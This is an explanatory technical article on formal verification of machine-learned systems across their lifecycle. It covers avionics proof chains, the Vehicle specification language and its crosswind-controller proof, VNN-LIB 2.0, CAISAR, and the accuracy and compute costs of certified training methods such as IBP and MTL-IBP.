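# Verifying an AI system from specification to monitoring: what a unified framework can cover and what it costs to compute

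## Lifecycle stages, verification and what a unified framework would join

In the lifecycle of an AI system built by machine learning, people decide what the system should do, collect data, train a model on the data, test the model, install it in a larger system, monitor it in use and eventually replace it with a retrained version. Engineers check something at almost every stage, usually with different tools and under different assumptions. A unified framework is a method that links these checks so that a result from one stage can serve as a premise at the next. For example, if a team proves in the laboratory that a neural network never advises a pilot to climb into oncoming traffic, the framework would have to ensure that this still holds for the software on board, with real sensors and after later updates.

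### Terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from software engineering. A specification states precisely what a system must or must not do, and under which conditions. For example, a specification might require a road-sign classifier to keep answering "stop" for a given photograph of a stop sign as long as no pixel changes by more than two per cent of its range. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, by proof, testing or both. Here that could mean testing the classifier on ten thousand altered photographs, or proving that it meets the specification for every permitted alteration.

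Validation checks whether the specification and the system meet the real need. A classifier could have the stop-sign property and still fail validation because its makers collected only German signs and the car drives in Britain. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), give this mismatch as an example of irrelevant data. They also note that machine-learning practitioners use "validation" to mean the repeated evaluation of a model during training, which helps them adjust the training algorithm and has little to do with users' needs.

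A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. Suppose a tool that calculates with exact real numbers reports that a controller's output can never exceed 100, but the controller's chip rounds its results and the output reaches 100.0001. The tool is unsound for that chip. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, found that exact verifiers for neural networks are typically unsound in this way.

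A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. Suppose a program variable can take only the values 2, 3 and 5. A tool that stores only the lowest and highest values cannot exclude 4, so it raises a false alarm over the true property "never 4". By Rice's theorem, no tool can automatically and exactly decide correctness for every program. Designers therefore give up full automation, generality or completeness. Urban and Miné still require soundness, which is the right priority for anyone who wants to join stages, because every later stage would rely on a false "proved", whereas a false alarm only takes an engineer some time to deal with.

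### What each stage hands on

Ashmore and colleagues divide the lifecycle into data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. A guarantee is easier to follow from beginning to end if we add specification as the first stage and separate monitoring and update from deployment.

| Stage | Artefact it hands on | What must be true before the next stage can rely on it |
|---|---|---|
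| Specification | Requirements, some of them as formal properties, and the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system should work | The requirements express what users need |
| Data and training | A trained model, and a separate data set for verification | The data represent the ODD |
| Checking the trained model | The model with a verification result: proofs, test scores, known limits | The model in the product is the one the team checked, down to its arithmetic |
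| Deployment | A running system that combines the model with conventional software and hardware | Inputs stay inside the ODD |
| Monitoring | Records of failures and violated assumptions, and new data | The monitor catches the departures that matter |
| Update | A changed model or a changed system, which goes back for checking | Someone has established which earlier results still hold |

The process is iterative. In Ashmore and colleagues' scheme, the team returns to training or to the data when a model fails verification, and it can use samples from operation in the next round of training. A guarantee therefore has to hold across the handovers in the right-hand column, some of which happen many times, but most verification tools work within a single row.

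### A chain that holds: avionics software

Such handovers can work in ordinary software. Airbus has been building formal verification tools into its avionics development since 2001, according to Souyris, Wiels and colleagues. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) describes how the company was linking these tools into one process.

Engineers first write a formal-language contract for each function in the program. One of the paper's examples is a function that reports whether a data transfer has finished. The contract requires the function to read the hardware's status register exactly once and to return "busy" if the transfer is still running, "error" if it has ended with a programming error, and "OK" otherwise. A compiler translates the contract into logical annotations on the C code. Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs, turns the code and annotations into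 proof obligations and passes them to an automatic solver, which in this example proved all of them without help.

To make the proofs easy enough for the solver, Frama-C assumes that pointers are valid, that they do not refer to overlapping memory and that arithmetic does not overflow. The proof of a single function does not establish these assumptions. Astrée, a static analyser (a tool that examines source code without running it), establishes them by covering the whole program to prove the absence of run-time errors. Fluctuat proves that rounding errors are small enough for Frama-C to treat floating-point numbers as real numbers. CompCert is a compiler with a machine-checked proof that the binary it produces behaves as the C source does. That proof requires the source to have no undefined behaviour (operations to which the C standard gives no meaning, such as reading past the end of an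 array), a condition that Astrée also establishes.

Write *S* for the source code, *B* for the binary and *R* for the declared ranges of the inputs. Leaving rounding aside, the argument has three steps:

- Astrée: if the inputs lie in *R*, then *S* has no run-time errors.
- Frama-C: if *S* has no run-time errors, then the proved functions of *S* meet their contracts.
- CompCert: if *S* has no undefined behaviour, then *B* behaves as *S* does.

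The proved functions therefore meet their contracts in *B* whenever the inputs lie in *R*. This result no longer depends on the intermediate assumptions. A unified framework for AI would have to reproduce this pattern, in which, most importantly, each tool's output has exactly the form that another tool's assumption requires.

Brahmi and colleagues reported that, in practice, proof could cover about 90 per cent of the code, with tests for the rest. About 90 per cent of the proofs ran automatically once engineers had supplied the loop invariants, which are statements that stay true on every pass through a loop. Urban and Miné give 95 per cent as the achieved rate of automatic proof, but Brahmi and colleagues give that figure as the target. Human reviewers still had to confirm some of the functions' preconditions. Airbus wanted to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75 per cent,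 but at that point expected a cut of 50 per cent.

The compiler link took the longest to gain official recognition. Under DO-178C, the international standard for avionics software, evidence about source code does not carry over to the binary unless the compilation step has its own assurance. In March 2026, the CompCert project announced that an avionics programme had for the first time claimed certification credit from the use of its compiler, for the new multi-function computer of the ATR 42/72 aircraft. That was 25 years after Airbus began, with software in which someone could write down a contract for every function.

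### Where learned systems break the pattern

The same chain cannot yet be applied to a camera that has to recognise pedestrians, because Frama-C requires a contract and nobody knows how to write one for this task. Instead, as Ashmore and colleagues put it, the data encode the requirements. But a data set is a finite list of examples and doesn't specify the right answer for the inputs between them. Even the examples can be ambiguous. A person walking astride a bicycle could be labelled a pedestrian or a cyclist, and if two labellers disagree, the requirement contradicts itself. Requirements are easier to write for networks with a handful of numerical inputs, such as those that advise an aircraft on how to avoid another, because engineers can state at least some of the required behaviour as inequalities over speeds and angles.

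Training replaces coding and compilation as the step between the requirement and the software that runs, and it has no counterpart to CompCert's theorem. An optimiser lowers the average error on the training examples, which guarantees nothing about any particular new input. Training is also a random process. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from an industrial working group on aircraft, trains and cars, names this randomness as one of two basic differences from classical software. The other is that data, rather than instructions, determine behaviour. The group analysed only models that finish learning before the system enters service.

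Proofs are harder to reuse after retraining a network than after editing conventional code. When an Airbus engineer rewrites the body of one C function, the proofs of the functions that call it still hold because they rely on its contract, not its code, and a process tool records which results depend on the changed file. Retraining can change every weight in a network at once. The old proof does not cover the new weights without further argument, and the network has no internal contracts to limit how much must be verified again.

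For conventional control software, *R* is a set of numerical input ranges, and a line of code can test whether a sensor reading lies within them. A grey-scale image of 256 by 256 pixels also has ranges, 0 to 255 for each pixel, but random noise falls within them just as a street scene does. The images a camera will actually deliver are a small subset of all possible images, and nobody has a formula for that subset. Ashmore and colleagues separate this operational domain, which includes images with a fly on the lens, from inputs that arise when another component fails, such as a cracked lens, and from inputs that an attacker constructs. A proof that covers one of these sets may not cover the others, and all three can change after the model goes into service.

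Part of the avionics chain still applies to a trained network, at least in principle. Once the network is written out as C code, a static analyser can look for overflows in it and a verified compiler can translate it. The binary then carries out the arithmetic in the C code faithfully, but there is no contract against which to check whether the result is right.

### The surveys of 2019 and 2021

In 2019, Ashmore and colleagues described their survey as the first to cover methods for producing assurance evidence across the whole lifecycle. They said earlier surveys had covered only one stage or one narrow aspect. For each stage, they listed the properties that each artefact should have, the methods that help to achieve them and the problems still open. A data set, for instance, should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. They assigned relevance to validation and the other three to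 verification. They listed eleven open problems for data management alone, including detecting backdoors that an attacker has planted in the data, measuring how well a data set covers the operational domain, and showing that simulated data resemble the real world. Ten of the eleven lay outside the learning of the model itself, in areas where they noted that the research literature was thin.

Two years later, Urban and Miné approached the subject from formal methods, using the avionics tools as their standard of comparison, and found the research uneven. The large majority of methods dealt with networks that had already been trained. Formal work on the training stage addressed only robustness to small changes of the input. They considered the software that collects and cleans data the most fragile part of the pipeline and often poorly tested, but found very little formal work on it, chiefly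 an analysis by Urban and a colleague that detects input data a program never uses. In April 2021 they concluded that verification of the entire pipeline was still far off, and argued that safety-critical uses required it. They proposed abstract interpretation, a general theory of sound approximation of program behaviour, as a possible common basis. Astrée and many neural network verifiers rest on it, so one analyser might some day handle both the learned and the conventional parts of a system.

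### Three ways to join the stages

Proposals for joining the stages differ in whether they pass a formula, an argument or a cryptographic certificate from one stage to the next.

With one formal specification, engineers write a property once, in a language with an exact meaning, and compilers translate it into the form each stage needs, such as a training objective, a query for a verifier, or a premise in the proof of the surrounding program. Airbus already does something like this for conventional code, compiling a single contract into either proof annotations or test checks. Vehicle, a specification language for neural networks, is meant to do the same for learned components. If the approach worked fully, it would produce a theorem about the complete system, for example that two aircraft keep a minimum distance whenever their starting positions and speeds lie in a stated set. The theorem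 would cover only what the formula states, so it would be of little use for the pedestrian camera.

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The evidence can be of any kind, so a proof about the controller, a test score for the camera and a review of how the data were produced can all support the same claim. AMLAS, a method for building such cases for machine-learned components, and the aviation standards now in preparation take this approach. A successful case would justify the decision to put the system into service and record the assumptions behind that decision. Of these devices, only an assurance case can include validation. However, people have to connect the evidence to the claims. They must judge whether a test score supports the claim above it, and no tool will report an error if they judge badly.

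In a chain of execution proofs, each proof is cryptographic evidence that a computation, such as a training step or a single answer from the model, took place as declared. With zero-knowledge proofs, the prover can keep the weights and the data secret. A complete chain would let an outsider confirm that the model now answering queries is the one the verification team examined, and that it came from the declared data by the declared procedure. The other two approaches normally rely on trust in the developer for this. The chain would not show that the model is safe, since a network trained on the wrong country's road signs can still have a valid execution proof.

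A project could use all of these together. Its assurance case might cite a theorem about the controller and an execution proof showing which weights were used, and rely on argument to show that the data is relevant.

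## One specification for training, proof and the surrounding program

Proving something about a program that contains a neural network takes at least three tools. A machine-learning framework such as TensorFlow trains the network. A network verifier checks the trained network. A proof assistant, in which people write mathematical proofs and the computer checks every step, deals with the conventional code and its physical surroundings. Each tool has its own input language. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers normally write the same property three times, relying only on informal judgement that the three versions mean the same thing.

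### How the versions come apart

Even a simple property can change on the way from one tool to another. Robustness to small changes of the input is an example. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write it as a limit on how far the output of a network f may move when the input moves from x̂ to x:

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

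*The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the predicted class to stay the same. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a stop sign a score of 0.51 for "stop" and 0.49 for "yield", and a slight change to the photograph swaps the two scores. With δ at 0.05, the network passes the first formula because its scores have barely moved, but it fails the second because it now gives the wrong answer. If the score for "stop" falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the network fails the first formula and passes the second. A team that trains for one formula and verifies the other may not understand why its well-trained networks keep failing verification. Cordeiro and colleagues report that researchers have found mismatches between training and verification objectives even for simple robustness properties.

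### The decomposition behind Vehicle

Vehicle's compiler generates all three versions from a single text. The language is based on a way of splitting the proof. A conventional program s needs a component for a job that nobody can program directly. A network f can do the job, but it works on lists of plain numbers, so the program also needs an embedding function e that converts real-world quantities into those numbers and an unembedding function u that converts the network's output back into such quantities. The component is u ∘ f ∘ e, which applies e, then f, then u, and the complete program is s(u ∘ f ∘ e).

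Daggitt and colleagues distinguish three properties. The system property Ψ is what people want from the complete program, for instance that a car stays on the road. The solution property Φ is what the program needs from the component, stated in real quantities such as metres. The network property Ξ is a statement about f alone, in the network's own numbers. Three lemmas connect them:

- **Lemma 1:** ∀h: Φ(h) ⇒ Ψ(s(h)). If a component has the solution property, the program that uses it has the system property, whatever is inside the component.
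- **Lemma 2:** ∀g: Ξ(g) ⇒ Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e). If a network has the network property, then the network together with its conversions has the solution property.
- **Lemma 3:** Ξ(f). The network that came out of training has the network property.

Substituting f for g in Lemma 2 and u ∘ f ∘ e for h in Lemma 1 gives Ψ(s(u ∘ f ∘ e)), the theorem about the complete program. Φ serves the same purpose as a function's contract in the Airbus process. Lemmas 1 and 2 hold for every component and every network, so retraining requires only a new proof of Lemma 3, as long as the conversions stay the same.

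Lemma 1 is routine to prove in a proof assistant, but Lemma 3 is harder because networks are large and have no meaningful parts to reason about one at a time. The largest network that anyone had verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons, according to Daggitt and colleagues, whereas specialised verifiers could handle properties of networks with up to millions of neurons. Neither kind of tool is suitable for Lemma 2.

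### The embedding gap

Engineers state requirements in metres, but networks learn best from normalised inputs, typically numbers between 0 and 1. If e maps the range from −4 to 4 metres onto the range from 0 to 1, a limit of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625, and the verifier receives only the normalised value. Network verifiers cannot reason about arbitrary conversion code; a proof assistant can, but someone would have to write Ξ into it by hand, and for an image network Ξ may have tens of thousands of inputs. Daggitt and colleagues call this lack of a practical method for Lemma 2 the embedding gap. If someone changes the normalisation range before retraining and forgets to update the verification file, the verifier may correctly prove a statement about the wrong distance.

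Scaling is the simple case. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input that can only be "yes" or "no", encoded as 0.0 and 1.0. An exact query would require the input to equal one of these two values, but each such constraint makes verification take much more computation, so people usually allow any value from 0.0 to 1.0. The verifier then also has to check values such as 0.97, which have no meaning in the application, and it may report a counterexample that could never occur.

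### A car in a crosswind

Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate the method on a car driving along a straight road of width 6 while a crosswind pushes it sideways. The wind speed shifts by at most 1 per time step but can build up to any strength over many steps. At each step, a sensor reports the car's sideways position with an error of at most 0.25. The controller receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity. The system property is that under these conditions the car never leaves the road, meaning its position stays within 3 of the middle.

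The condition on the controller follows from a short calculation. In the model, the car's sideways movement in one step is its velocity plus the wind speed. From one step to the next, this movement changes only by the controller's output and the wind shift. Therefore:

next position = 2 · position − previous position + controller(x, y) + wind shift

The controller does not know the true positions, only the readings, each of which is a position plus an error. Substituting the readings gives:

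next position = [controller(x, y) + 2x − y] + wind shift − 2 · current error + previous error

The terms outside the bracket add up to at most 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. The road offers 3 on either side, which leaves 1.25 for the bracket. This is the solution property Φ:

|controller(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25

The expression 2x − y equals x + (x − y), which is the car's next position if it keeps moving as it did between the last two readings. The controller has to correct this forecast to within 1.25 of the middle. The limit on readings is 3.25 because a car within 3 of the middle produces a reading within 3.25. If two successive readings are within that limit, the next position is within 3, so the next reading is again within 3.25 and the argument repeats. A car that starts at rest in the middle of the road, in still air and with an exact first reading, meets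 the initial conditions. Daggitt and colleagues carried out this induction in Agda, a proof assistant, for arbitrarily long sequences of wind shifts and sensor errors.

### What the compiler produces

The engineer writes Φ once, in metres, together with the normalisation (x + 4)/8 and a declaration that the controller is a network with two inputs and one output. The Vehicle compiler generates a different output from this text for each tool.

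For training, it generates a loss function, a number that measures how badly the network violates the property. TensorFlow can train the network to reduce this number. This makes the network more likely to satisfy the property but doesn't guarantee it, so the verifier still has to check the trained network.

For verification, it generates queries for Marabou, a network verifier that searches for values satisfying a list of constraints. The compiler therefore has to describe a violation. It replaces x by 8x₀ − 4 and y by 8x₁ − 4, where x₀ and x₁ are the network's normalised inputs, and writes y₀ for the network's output. The bracket becomes y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4, which can be too high or too low. That makes two queries, both with x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625:

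- y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≥ 5.25
- y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≤ 2.75

If Marabou shows that neither query has a solution, the network has the property. If Marabou finds a solution, Vehicle converts it back into metres, so the engineer sees two sensor readings at which the controller fails.

For Agda, the compiler writes out the property in metres, in the form that the induction needs. The network appears only as a name with a type. When Agda checks the property, it calls Vehicle, which looks up the verification result in a stored record instead of running Marabou again. The record includes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the network file, so if someone has since retrained the network, the hash no longer matches and the Agda proof fails. A handover between stages needs this kind of check, which is missing when people write out three separate versions of the specification.

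Some links in this chain still depend on trust. Daggitt and colleagues proved, in Agda, that the loss function and the verifier queries correspond to the specification, but did not prove this for the Agda export. Agda accepts Vehicle's answer about the network without checking it, so an error in Marabou would carry over into the theorem. Vehicle also treats networks as if they computed with exact real numbers. It can express only what Marabou can decide. If a specification multiplies two unknowns or contains a statement of the form "for every input there is another such that...", the compiler rejects it and reports the reason.

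Daggitt and colleagues believe this was the first complete modular proof about such a program to combine a network verifier with a proof assistant. They call the example "a toy scenario", chosen because it fits into a paper. A real car has more complicated dynamics and has to reach destinations and avoid obstacles. This controller doesn't need a network, because the formula y − 2x makes the bracket exactly zero. The example shows that the links can fit together. Whether they would hold for a task that justifies using a network depends largely on whether anyone can write down Φ.

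### VNN-LIB and its second version

Vehicle, as described in 2025, generates queries for one verifier. Most of the field exchanges queries in VNN-LIB, a plain format for stating constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. The network comes in a separate file in ONNX, a standard format for trained models. VNN-LIB does not aim to bridge the embedding gap, so a tool such as Vehicle or CAISAR has to translate the engineer's requirement into constraints on the network's own inputs and outputs. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB was also verbose. Cordeiro and colleagues show a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

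A more serious problem was that the specification language itself had no proper specification. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists four faults in the old version and explains how the new one fixes them. Daggitt (2025) announced the new version in December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*.

| Fault in version 1.0 | Consequence | Repair in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
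| No formal syntax | Verifiers accepted incompatible variants of the language | A formal grammar, with ready-made parsers |
| One network with one input and one output | Users merged several networks into one file, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed | Several networks, inputs and outputs, and access to hidden layers |
| No numeric types | A verifier could assume exact real numbers for a network that runs on rounded ones | A declared type for every input and output; the type "real" explicitly permits the idealisation |
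| No formal semantics | Nobody could prove that a tool reads or writes queries correctly | A mathematical definition of what each query asks, checked for consistency in Agda |

The "real" type is a compromise, because excluding every verifier that ignores rounding would have left the standard with few users. The author of a query must at least state in the file that the verifier may ignore rounding, so anyone who relies on the result later can see this.

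ONNX still has no formal semantics. A working group has been preparing one for a subset of the format since 2024, but in 2026 Roy and colleagues knew of no release date. They therefore define VNN-LIB relative to a "network theory", a list of everything a model format must define before a query has an exact meaning. Until someone supplies these definitions for ONNX, VNN-LIB's semantics are precise only if the model file also has a precise meaning.

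The most useful addition for a lifecycle framework is the ability to refer to two networks with the same structure but different weights in one query. An engineer can check whether a retrained or compressed network's outputs stay close to its predecessor's over a given input region, and the verifier can reuse what it derives about one network when it examines the other.

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verifiers, has adopted the new format. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that every benchmark in the main track had a version 2.0 specification, though tools fell back on version 1.0 for constructs they did not support. The organisers also tightened the rule for counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it violated the property to within a small numerical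 tolerance. Relaxing the constraints in this way changed the property being checked, so one verifier could prove the original property while another refuted the relaxed one, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample refutes another tool's proof only if it satisfies the original constraints with no tolerance when the organisers run the network in a fixed reference environment.

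### CAISAR

CAISAR, a platform from the French research institute CEA-List, is closer to Vehicle in purpose. Users write properties in WhyML, an established language for specifying and verifying conventional programs, and CAISAR translates them for nine verification tools. To handle the embedding gap, CAISAR builds the normalisation into the network as extra operations, so the verifier receives a larger network whose inputs are the original quantities, whereas Vehicle removes the metres by algebra before the verifier starts.

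Alberti and colleagues tested how verifiers handle properties written in the original quantities, with the normalisation built in. They used ACAS Xu, a long-standing benchmark of small networks that advise an aircraft on avoiding another. One of its ten properties requires that, when the intruder is distant and slow, the score for "clear of conflict" stay at or below 1,500. Published verification files contain normalised versions of these numbers. The verifier PyRAT proved six of the ten properties within the time limit using the normalised versions. Using the original quantities, it proved two and ran out of time on the others. Another verifier, nnenum, gave the same answers for both versions on seven properties but crashed on three with the original quantities. The Python version of Marabou reported counterexamples to three properties that, judging by the normalised versions, should have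 none. These are only false alarms, but the experiment shows that the same tool can give different answers for two mathematically equivalent encodings of one requirement.

CAISAR can also state properties that its underlying verifiers cannot check. Alberti and colleagues specified that the outputs of two networks must not differ by more than 0.125 for any valid input, and every verifier they tried timed out.

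The ACAS Xu experiment shows that CAISAR solves the embedding gap for normalisation, though with a drawback. This contradicts Daggitt and colleagues, who write that CAISAR does not solve the gap. However, CAISAR does not generate a training objective, and its published examples include no proof about a surrounding program. Vehicle covers more stages, while CAISAR supports more verifiers and lets users compare their results.

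### Where nobody can write the formula

A lane position is a number, so a requirement about it can be an inequality. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives exact formulas for other specifications, such as requiring a network to compute the maximum of its inputs or sort them. But a programmer could write the functions for those tasks, and for the car, directly. An exact formula for the pedestrian camera would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector. Daggitt and colleagues accept that Vehicle is not easy to apply to computer vision, or to language, where test sets usually replace a specification.

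For images, researchers use local robustness instead, as in the stop-sign specification. The network must keep giving each labelled image its label as long as no pixel changes by more than ε. A single VNN-COMP problem can consist of one image, one value of ε and a time limit. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the small regions around the training examples stand in for the set of inputs the network will receive in use, which also has no formula.

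The approximation is poor, because images that look alike to a person can be far apart pixel by pixel. Suppose ε is two per cent of the pixel range and a pedestrian in a dark coat stands in front of a white wall. If the camera shifts by one pixel, the pixels along the edge of the coat change by most of their range, so the new image lies far outside the region and the proof for the old image does not cover it. Dusk, rain or a parked car that half hides the person also moves the image outside the region. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a case in which stop-sign detection broke down severely when extreme conditions combined with a tree in front of the sign. A small region around a clear photograph of the sign would not include that view.

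The specification can also be flawed inside the regions. It applies the central image's label to the whole region, so if that label is wrong, it requires the wrong answer throughout. Another version uses no correct label and requires only that the class stay the same, so a network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image satisfies it. No user's need determines ε either. A distant figure at dusk may differ from the road behind it by less than two per cent in every pixel. The region around that image then includes a picture of the empty road, for which the specification requires the answer "pedestrian".

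A classifier that was literally robust everywhere, and not just around chosen images, would be useless. Any image can be turned into any other in small steps, so a network whose answer never changes over a small step gives the same answer to every image. Workable definitions of global robustness therefore make exceptions near the boundary between classes, for instance by applying only where the network is confident. According to OCaml's *package caisar* (2025), CAISAR has supported global robustness properties since version 5.0, released in December 2025. Such a property can cover the whole input domain, but it contains no more information about pedestrians than the local version does, so a network can satisfy it and still be confidently wrong.

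Two papers from 2025 try to specify more than robustness. *RBT4DNN* argues that robustness alone cannot define a correct component, and it states requirements over features that people can name instead of over pixels. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* addresses the requirement that a driving network always choose a right turn if the image indicates one. The formal version, written in VNN-LIB, refers to a bounded region of the inputs to a combined network. A verifier can prove that the output is "right" everywhere in that region. It cannot determine whether the region contains the images that a driver would read as a right turn, which is a question for validation.

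## Training a network so that its behaviour can be proved

A network may satisfy its specification even though no verifier can prove that it does. How engineers train the network largely determines what a verifier can prove about it and how long verification takes.

### Why ordinary training is not enough

Ordinary training only lowers the average error, so a change to an image that no person would notice can alter the network's answer. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which searches the permitted changes to each image for one that makes the network's error as large as possible, then trains the network on the altered image.

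Adversarially trained networks resist attacks fairly well, but verifiers can prove very little about them. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained one on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 2/255 of its range. The network still classified 73 per cent of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. A complete verifier, given up to 600 seconds per image, proved robustness for 1.2 per cent of the first 500 images. With changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding network withstood the attacks on 42 per cent of images, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any.

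Much of the difficulty comes from the ReLU, a function that returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. A neuron is unstable over a region of network inputs if its own input is positive at some points in the region and negative at others. A ReLU network without unstable neurons is linear in that region, which makes it easy to check. Each unstable neuron can double the number of linear pieces that a complete verifier has to consider, so 40 of them could mean a trillion pieces. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) estimated the share of unstable neurons by sampling. The share was highest after ordinary training, considerably lower after adversarial training, and lowest after certified training, which optimises computed worst-case bounds.

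### Interval bounds on a small network

The cheapest way to compute such bounds is interval bound propagation (IBP). It replaces each value in the network by an interval that is certain to contain it. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The calculation goes through the network layer by layer:

- The first layer computes x and −x. Both lie in [−1, 1].
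- ReLU turns negative values into 0, so both results lie in [0, 1].
- The last layer adds them. The sum lies in [0, 2].

The true range is [0, 1], because one of the two terms is always zero. IBP keeps a separate interval for each neuron and loses the fact that both neurons depend on the same x. The output could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time. The result is still sound: y never exceeds 2. But if the specification requires y to stay at or below 1.5, IBP cannot prove it, although it is true. (Complete verifiers get round this by splitting the problem, here at x = 0.)

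For a larger layer with weights W and offsets b, the program stores the centre c and the radius r of each interval. The new centres are Wc + b and the new radii are |W|r, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. The program then applies ReLU to the two ends of each interval. The calculation takes about as much work as running the network twice. However, the excess width builds up from layer to layer, and according to Mao and colleagues it grows exponentially with depth. In a deep network trained in the ordinary way, the final intervals are usually far too wide to prove anything.

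### Putting the bounds into the loss

Certified training makes the network fit the method of proof. For each training image, the program computes the lowest score that the correct class could get anywhere in the permitted region and the highest score that each other class could get. It then calculates the usual loss as if all these scores occurred together. The true worst case cannot be worse than that, so:

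loss at the attack point ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss from the interval bounds

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst alteration that an attack finds, which can be small even though a worse alteration exists. Interval bound propagation (IBP) training instead lowers an upper bound on the loss over all allowed alterations. Once the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, the intervals prove that the network is robust around that input image.

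The small network also shows why this reduces accuracy. Suppose its two terms have adjustable weights, so that y = a · ReLU(x) + b · ReLU(−x), and the training target is y = 1 at both ends. The accurate solution, a = b = 1, already satisfies the limit of 1.5, but its interval bound is a + b = 2. To bring the bound down to 1.5, training has to shrink the weights, for example to 0.75 each, and the network then outputs 0.75 where the target is 1.

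One would expect tighter bounds to do less damage. In practice, networks trained with tighter bounds generally do worse than networks trained with plain intervals, which researchers attribute to a less smooth loss that is harder to optimise. The more successful recent methods instead mix the two sides of the inequality. MTL-IBP, one of the best of them, uses

(1 − α) · loss at the attack point + α · loss from the interval bounds

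In CTBench, a benchmark by Mao and colleagues, the best α on CIFAR-10 was 0.01 for changes of 2/255 and 0.5 for changes of 8/255. Even at 0.01, where the intervals have only a slight influence, the network is far easier to verify than an adversarially trained one.

The mixed loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove robustness, which has to be proved with a verifier. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP alone proved robustness for 54.2 per cent of the test images on the network trained purely with IBP, and a complete verifier raised this to 56.0 per cent. On the MTL-IBP network, IBP proved 0.6 per cent and the complete verifier 64.4 per cent. A project that wants to repeat its proofs with little computation, for example after every update, may therefore be better off with the network trained purely with IBP, even though fewer images can be proved robust on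 it.

### Losses derived from formulas

Vehicle instead generates a loss from the specification. For example, the controller of the car in the crosswind must keep the absolute value of a certain expression below 1.25. A simple translation of this requirement gives the loss max(0, |expression| − 1.25), which is zero when the requirement holds and grows with the violation. Differentiable logics, which are rules for translating logical formulas into losses, extend this to larger formulas, for instance by adding the penalties of two requirements joined by "and". This method can express many more properties than certified training, whose benchmarks deal almost entirely with robustness around given images.

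The training program can compute the penalty only at particular inputs, which it samples or finds by an attack, so a penalty of zero does not prove that the property holds for every input. Suppose the specification for the small network, with both weights at 1, requires y to stay at or below 0.8. The penalty is zero at x = −0.5, 0 and 0.5, but at x = 1 the output is 1, which breaks the limit. A loss based on intervals would penalise this network, because its upper bound on y is 2. With the limit of 1.5, however, it would still penalise the network even though the network has the property.

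Cordeiro and colleagues call translating formulas into losses the weakest form of property-based training. They say that IBP and certified training give stronger guarantees but can express few properties, and that how these methods might fit into larger verification pipelines still needs investigation. Even if a formula-based loss falls to zero, training therefore gives the verification stage only the network, without a guarantee to use as a premise.

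### What provability costs

Published comparisons used to favour whichever method was new, because its inventors tuned it carefully and copied the older results from earlier papers. CTBench trains all methods in one code base, with systematic tuning and the same seven-layer network of more than ten million parameters. Besides CIFAR-10, it uses MNIST (handwritten digits) and TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 classes, at 64 by 64 pixels). In the table, "proved" means the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer.

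| Data and largest pixel change | Ordinary training: accuracy | IBP: accuracy / proved | MTL-IBP: accuracy / proved | MTL-IBP: hours to train / to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.5% | 98.5% / 93.8% | 98.7% / 93.9% | 1.5 / 12 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.3% | 67.5% / 56.0% | 78.8% / 64.4% | 10 / 75 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.3% | 48.5% / 35.3% | 54.3% / 35.4% | 6 / 16 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 48.0% | 26.8% / 19.8% | 36.0% / 27.7% | 42 / 1.4 |

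The loss of accuracy is negligible for digits but severe for photographs. A network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, or about three per cent, in each pixel misclassifies nearly half of the unaltered photographs. At this setting, training with MTL-IBP gives hardly more provable robustness than training with IBP, a method from 2018.

Mao and colleagues calculate that IBP takes twice as long per batch of training examples as ordinary training. CROWN-IBP, which tightens the last bounds with linear estimates, takes four times as long, and MTL-IBP takes M + 2 times as long, where M is the number of steps in the attack. They did not time ordinary training, but in their measurements MTL-IBP took two to three times as long as IBP. If IBP does take twice as long as ordinary training, MTL-IBP takes roughly four to six times as long. The program also has to enlarge the permitted region gradually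 from zero, which can lengthen the training schedule. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, verifying 10,000 test images took more than seven times as long as training, with both running on a single graphics processor.

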